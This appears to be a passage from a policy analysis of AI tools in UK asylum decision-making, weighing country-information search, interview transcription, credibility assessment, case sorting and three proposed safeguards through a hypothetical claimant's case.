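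ACCORD's *Paper on Ethical considerations for the use of Artificial Intelligence in COI*, which UNHCR commissioned, stresses that country information is qualitative and depends on context, and that AI must not weaken existing quality standards. For example, a researcher who relies on a local radio station has to know who owns it and whom its reporters fear. Kanoulas is more optimistic and suggests using models to compare sources and flag conflicts between them. UNHCR sees a wider role for AI and, EUAA (2025) reports, wants to use it to "enhance refugee status determination processes".

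These views are compatible if software widens the search and a person decides how much weight to give each source. ACCORD points out that a researcher can more easily check a summary of documents she already has than material a model has found, though the model may find something she would have missed. Checking every source in full would lose much of that benefit. A sensible compromise is to check the few sources that a decision depends on, provided someone can identify them.

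### Interviewing and judging credibility

The arguments for keeping a human interviewer concern both dignity and accuracy. Honkonen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Migration*, drafted a resolution for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly under which AI would never replace caseworkers in "interactions and decision-making". The Assembly's migration committee backed the draft unanimously in June 2025, although the text also states that AI may sometimes reduce human error. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the barristers' opinion discussed earlier, cites research in which language models struggled with ambiguity and implied meaning. Yusuf's "water committee" is an example of both, since the phrase is ambiguous and lets him avoid saying a dangerous name.

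Some evidence counts against reserving interviews for a person. Lucas and colleagues found in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) that people in a health interview disclosed more when they believed that no human was controlling the virtual interviewer. A rape survivor might also find a machine easier to talk to than an official. But asylum applicants know that a government will read their answers, so the effect may not apply to them.

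Software that only transcribes the interview creates the record that every later check relies on, though it seems much less controversial. The barristers say the Home Office is gradually introducing automated transcription, and they know of no public figures on its accuracy. They cite American research in which speech recognition made more mistakes with speakers from some racial groups. If the software mistranscribes the word for rifles, an official who reads the whole transcript will still miss them unless she goes back to the recording.

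For credibility, Kinchin's objection concerns the kind of reasoning involved. A predictive system looks for patterns in past cases, whereas an asylum official has to choose the best explanation for incomplete evidence, which philosophers call abductive reasoning. Kinchin draws on a scheme with five considerations:

- how clearly the leading explanation beats its rivals
- how plausible it is on its own
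- how thoroughly the official looked for other explanations
- whether she needs to reach a conclusion yet or could gather more evidence
- what a mistake would cost

An official who applied this to Yusuf's case would have to compare a private quarrel with at least one other explanation for armed men at night. Kinchin adds that officials often have their own theory, typically that the claimant is an economic migrant who is lying, and that nobody tests it because the officials never state it.

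Kinchin's argument works well against software trained to predict outcomes, but it is weaker against current language models, which can propose rival explanations when asked. Ellen Hertz and colleagues suggest using AI to set out an explanation for each possible outcome and make the official reconsider. They also suggest having software alert officials to unusual patterns, such as a long run of refusals. These alerts could expose a careless official, but they could also push a careful one towards the office average, which may be wrong.

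Few people defend software that scores credibility directly. Honkonen's draft would ban it, along with emotion recognition, for lack of scientific validity. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination* (Kinchin and Mougouei, 2022) concludes that AI could help in refugee decisions only if the law stopped asking whether the claimant feels afraid. This proposal would change the legal test to make it easier to automate. It might also spare claimants from having to look frightened enough, but an official would still have to decide whether the events they describe happened.

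### Applying country conditions and refusing

Prediction has the least information to draw on when general information must be applied to one person. Ellen Hertz and colleagues argue that current models are good at finding risks across large collections of data but poor at judging a low-probability risk to one individual, which is what refugee law requires. A system might estimate that 2% of northern farmers suffer violence, but Yusuf's risk depends on the fact that the commander has already sent men to his house.

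Software could still help officials see connections between claims. Kinchin describes Case Matcher, a Dutch government tool that finds earlier asylum files containing similar words but does not predict the outcome. It might show that several farmers from one valley had mentioned rifles and a water committee. An official might take the similarity as support for Yusuf's account, or suspect that the farmers had copied a story, so she would have to look at how the accounts arose.

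Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) suggest another use, which is to show officials how uncertain their predictions are. This could reduce overconfidence, but they warn that it would hurt claimants in systems that resolve doubt against them. A display of uncertainty helps Yusuf if an official who is unsure about the militia gives him the benefit of the doubt, but it makes a refusal more likely if she treats uncertainty as a failure to prove his case.

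The arguments from authority and accountability are strongest for the refusal itself. Canada has used software since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications and approve the eligibility of simple ones, but only an officer can refuse. Australia grants some simple visas automatically. Neither country uses these systems for asylum. Kinchin told Tse (2025), in *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning*, that a human decision-maker "must always retain final control".

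Coglianese and Lehr would reply that the officials who approve a system can answer for its refusals, and may be easier to hold to account than a caseworker who has left by the time of the appeal. But the officials could explain only why they chose the system. Yusuf needs someone who had the power to count the night visit and can explain why it was not counted.

A human signature provides this only under certain conditions. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says the signer needs professional knowledge, information that did not come from the AI, and real as well as legal authority to reject its output. It doubts that asylum systems with poor training and political pressure reliably meet these conditions. Independent information is the condition most likely to be missing for an APS answer about Yusuf's valley.

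### Hearing the appeal

An appeal protects claimants largely because somebody else looks at the evidence again. If both stages rely on the same summary, it can make the whole procedure worse even while improving each stage on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official and a judge each read the full transcript and independently miss a decisive fact 20% of the time. Both miss it in only 4% of cases. If both instead rely on a summary that omits the fact 15% of the time, each misses it less often than before, but both miss it in 15% of cases unless a lawyer points it out.

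This is a reason for the judge to work from the original evidence, whatever the official used. It doesn't count against software that helps a lawyer find similar cases or translation errors. Ellen Hertz and colleagues favour such software because claimants have far fewer resources than the state.

Software could also analyse judges' decisions. Kinchin describes a French project, SupraLegem, which found that some judges rejected migrants' appeals more often than others even though the courts assigned cases at random. France then banned using machine learning to make such predictions. Supporters of a ban can argue that judges who are constantly measured may change their decisions to protect their statistics. But a ban also hides the differences that make the best case for reform. Publishing figures properly adjusted for caseload, without using them to discipline individual judges, would partly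 address both concerns.

### What three safeguards would catch

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend ACS and APS. It would prefer clearer CPINs, ordinary search tools and more or better-trained staff. If the tools stay in use, the three main proposals for making them safer would each catch different faults: showing applicants the summary, requiring officials to read the full evidence before refusing, and having country specialists audit the output.

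| Fault | Applicant sees the summary | Full reading before refusal | Specialist audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case summary omits the night visit | Probably caught | Probably caught | Missed |
| The search answer omits the CPIN's warning about armed groups | Missed unless he also sees the answer | Probably caught | Caught if sampled |
| The official misunderstands "water committee" | Depends on the wording | Probably missed | Caught only if the specialist knows the valley |
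| The official grants an unfounded claim | Usually missed | Missed | Rarely caught |

### Letting applicants correct the summary

Claimants are the obvious people to check a summary of their own words. Applicants can already obtain the transcript and recording, but the summary would show Yusuf what the official might be reading instead. The Refugee Law Initiative's *Deferring Accountability, Not Obligation* (2026) describes generative AI as reconstructing testimony, so a chance to object matters more for a summary than for an index. Open Rights Group adds that outsiders could use the corrections to assess the tool's accuracy.

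Whether this would help Yusuf depends on the summary's wording. If it calls his case an "irrigation dispute", he will probably protest that it had nothing to do with irrigation. If it says that "the water committee threatened him", he will approve it, because in his valley that means the militia threatened him. He and the official would then agree on a text that they understand differently.

Applicants also may not know which facts matter legally, and those without a lawyer would probably catch fewer errors. The summary would need translating, and a machine translation could hide an error or add one. An official might treat a correction as a change of story, or silence as agreement. The rules would have to bar both inferences and keep the transcript as the authoritative record.

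Having applicants check a translated summary may cost little compared with a bad decision. The barristers cite a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If translating a summary and handling the reply costs £60, doing so for 100 applicants would cost £6,000, as much as one and a half appeals. If 9 of the 100 summaries are faulty, as in the Home Office's pilot, and applicants find half of the faults, they would prompt four or five corrections. The scheme would pay for itself if about one correction in three prevented an appeal. Specialists have failed a larger share of live summaries, and at that rate the scheme would break even if a smaller share of corrections prevented appeals. The checks would also delay decisions, perhaps by a week or two, which would be hard on people waiting in asylum accommodation.

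### Reading everything only before a refusal

Under the second proposal, an official could grant a claim from the summary but would have to read the full transcript and country note before refusing. This puts the effort into refusals, where a mistake is most dangerous. The proposal resembles the Canadian and Australian visa systems, and the barristers raise the related idea of using AI only for claimants who clearly qualify.

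This rule is weaker on paper than the present UK rule, which tells officials to read everything in every case, but it could still be an improvement if officials obeyed it more often. The barristers want technical measures that make officials open the sources, and a record of each step. Such a record can show that an official had the transcript open for only 40 seconds, but even an hour's reading time would not prove that she understood it.

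The rule would save much less time than ministers have claimed for ACS. Officials in the pilot saved 23 minutes per transcript. If they granted 40% of claims and saved the time only on those, the average saving would be about nine minutes, before subtracting the time spent on summaries of claims they then refused. The rule would also make each refusal slower than a grant, so an official with a productivity target would have a reason to grant doubtful claims. Governments would object to that, and to granting protection to somebody whose full transcript mentions involvement in war crimes. A separate security check would deal with only some of these cases.

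The official would also read the transcript after the summary had inclined her to refuse. She might notice the rifles but interpret them as part of the quarrel over fees. Giving the file to a colleague who has not seen the summary would be a better check, but would require another full reading. "Refusal" would have to include granting less than the claimant sought. Otherwise an official could give Yusuf a weaker form of permission to stay without reading the evidence that he is a refugee.

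Chatham House warns that sorting cases can do harm even when software never refuses anyone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claimants deserve protection, and software selects 300 claims as clear grants, 294 of them correctly. Of the remaining 700 claimants, 206 deserve protection, so the share has fallen from 50% to 29%. Yusuf's unusual claim would almost certainly be among these 700. Officials who now see mostly weak claims may become more suspicious of every claimant in this group.

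If an authority builds software to identify easy grants, a later government could use much of it to identify easy refusals. Chatham House describes a US immigration tool meant to recommend whether to detain or release people. Officials changed its settings to suit the policy of the day, until it could in effect no longer recommend release.

### Audits by country specialists

Specialists know what a good answer should contain, so they could find omissions that neither Yusuf nor the official would notice. Alsherif and Deen want the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, which oversees expert reviews of Home Office country material, to consider the use of AI summaries. If a specialist found that APS kept omitting the warning about armed groups, the Home Office could correct the fault for every later claimant. It would also have to look for people it had already refused, because an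 audit after the decision would not help them by itself.

Some auditors should come from outside the team that wrote the notes. A Home Office researcher who compares an answer about elected committees with the CPIN will find that the two match. But an outside expert on the region might know that armed groups have taken over some committees, though even she may not know about the one in Yusuf's valley.

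Random sampling works poorly for small nationalities and would be even worse for a single valley. If one answer in 1,000 concerns the valley, the chance that a random sample of 200 includes at least one is

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18.$$

Auditors would do better to choose countries and regions with few sources, then ask the tool their own questions. They would also need to vary the wording, because an expert who types "militia control of irrigation" may get a much better answer than an official who types "water committee".

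If a specialist needs two hours to research each question independently, auditing 200 answers takes 400 hours, or nearly 11 weeks of one person's time. That is a small expense for a national asylum system but a large demand on a research team of about 20. The Home Office would have to hire more specialists or accept that the audits would leave less time for updating the notes.
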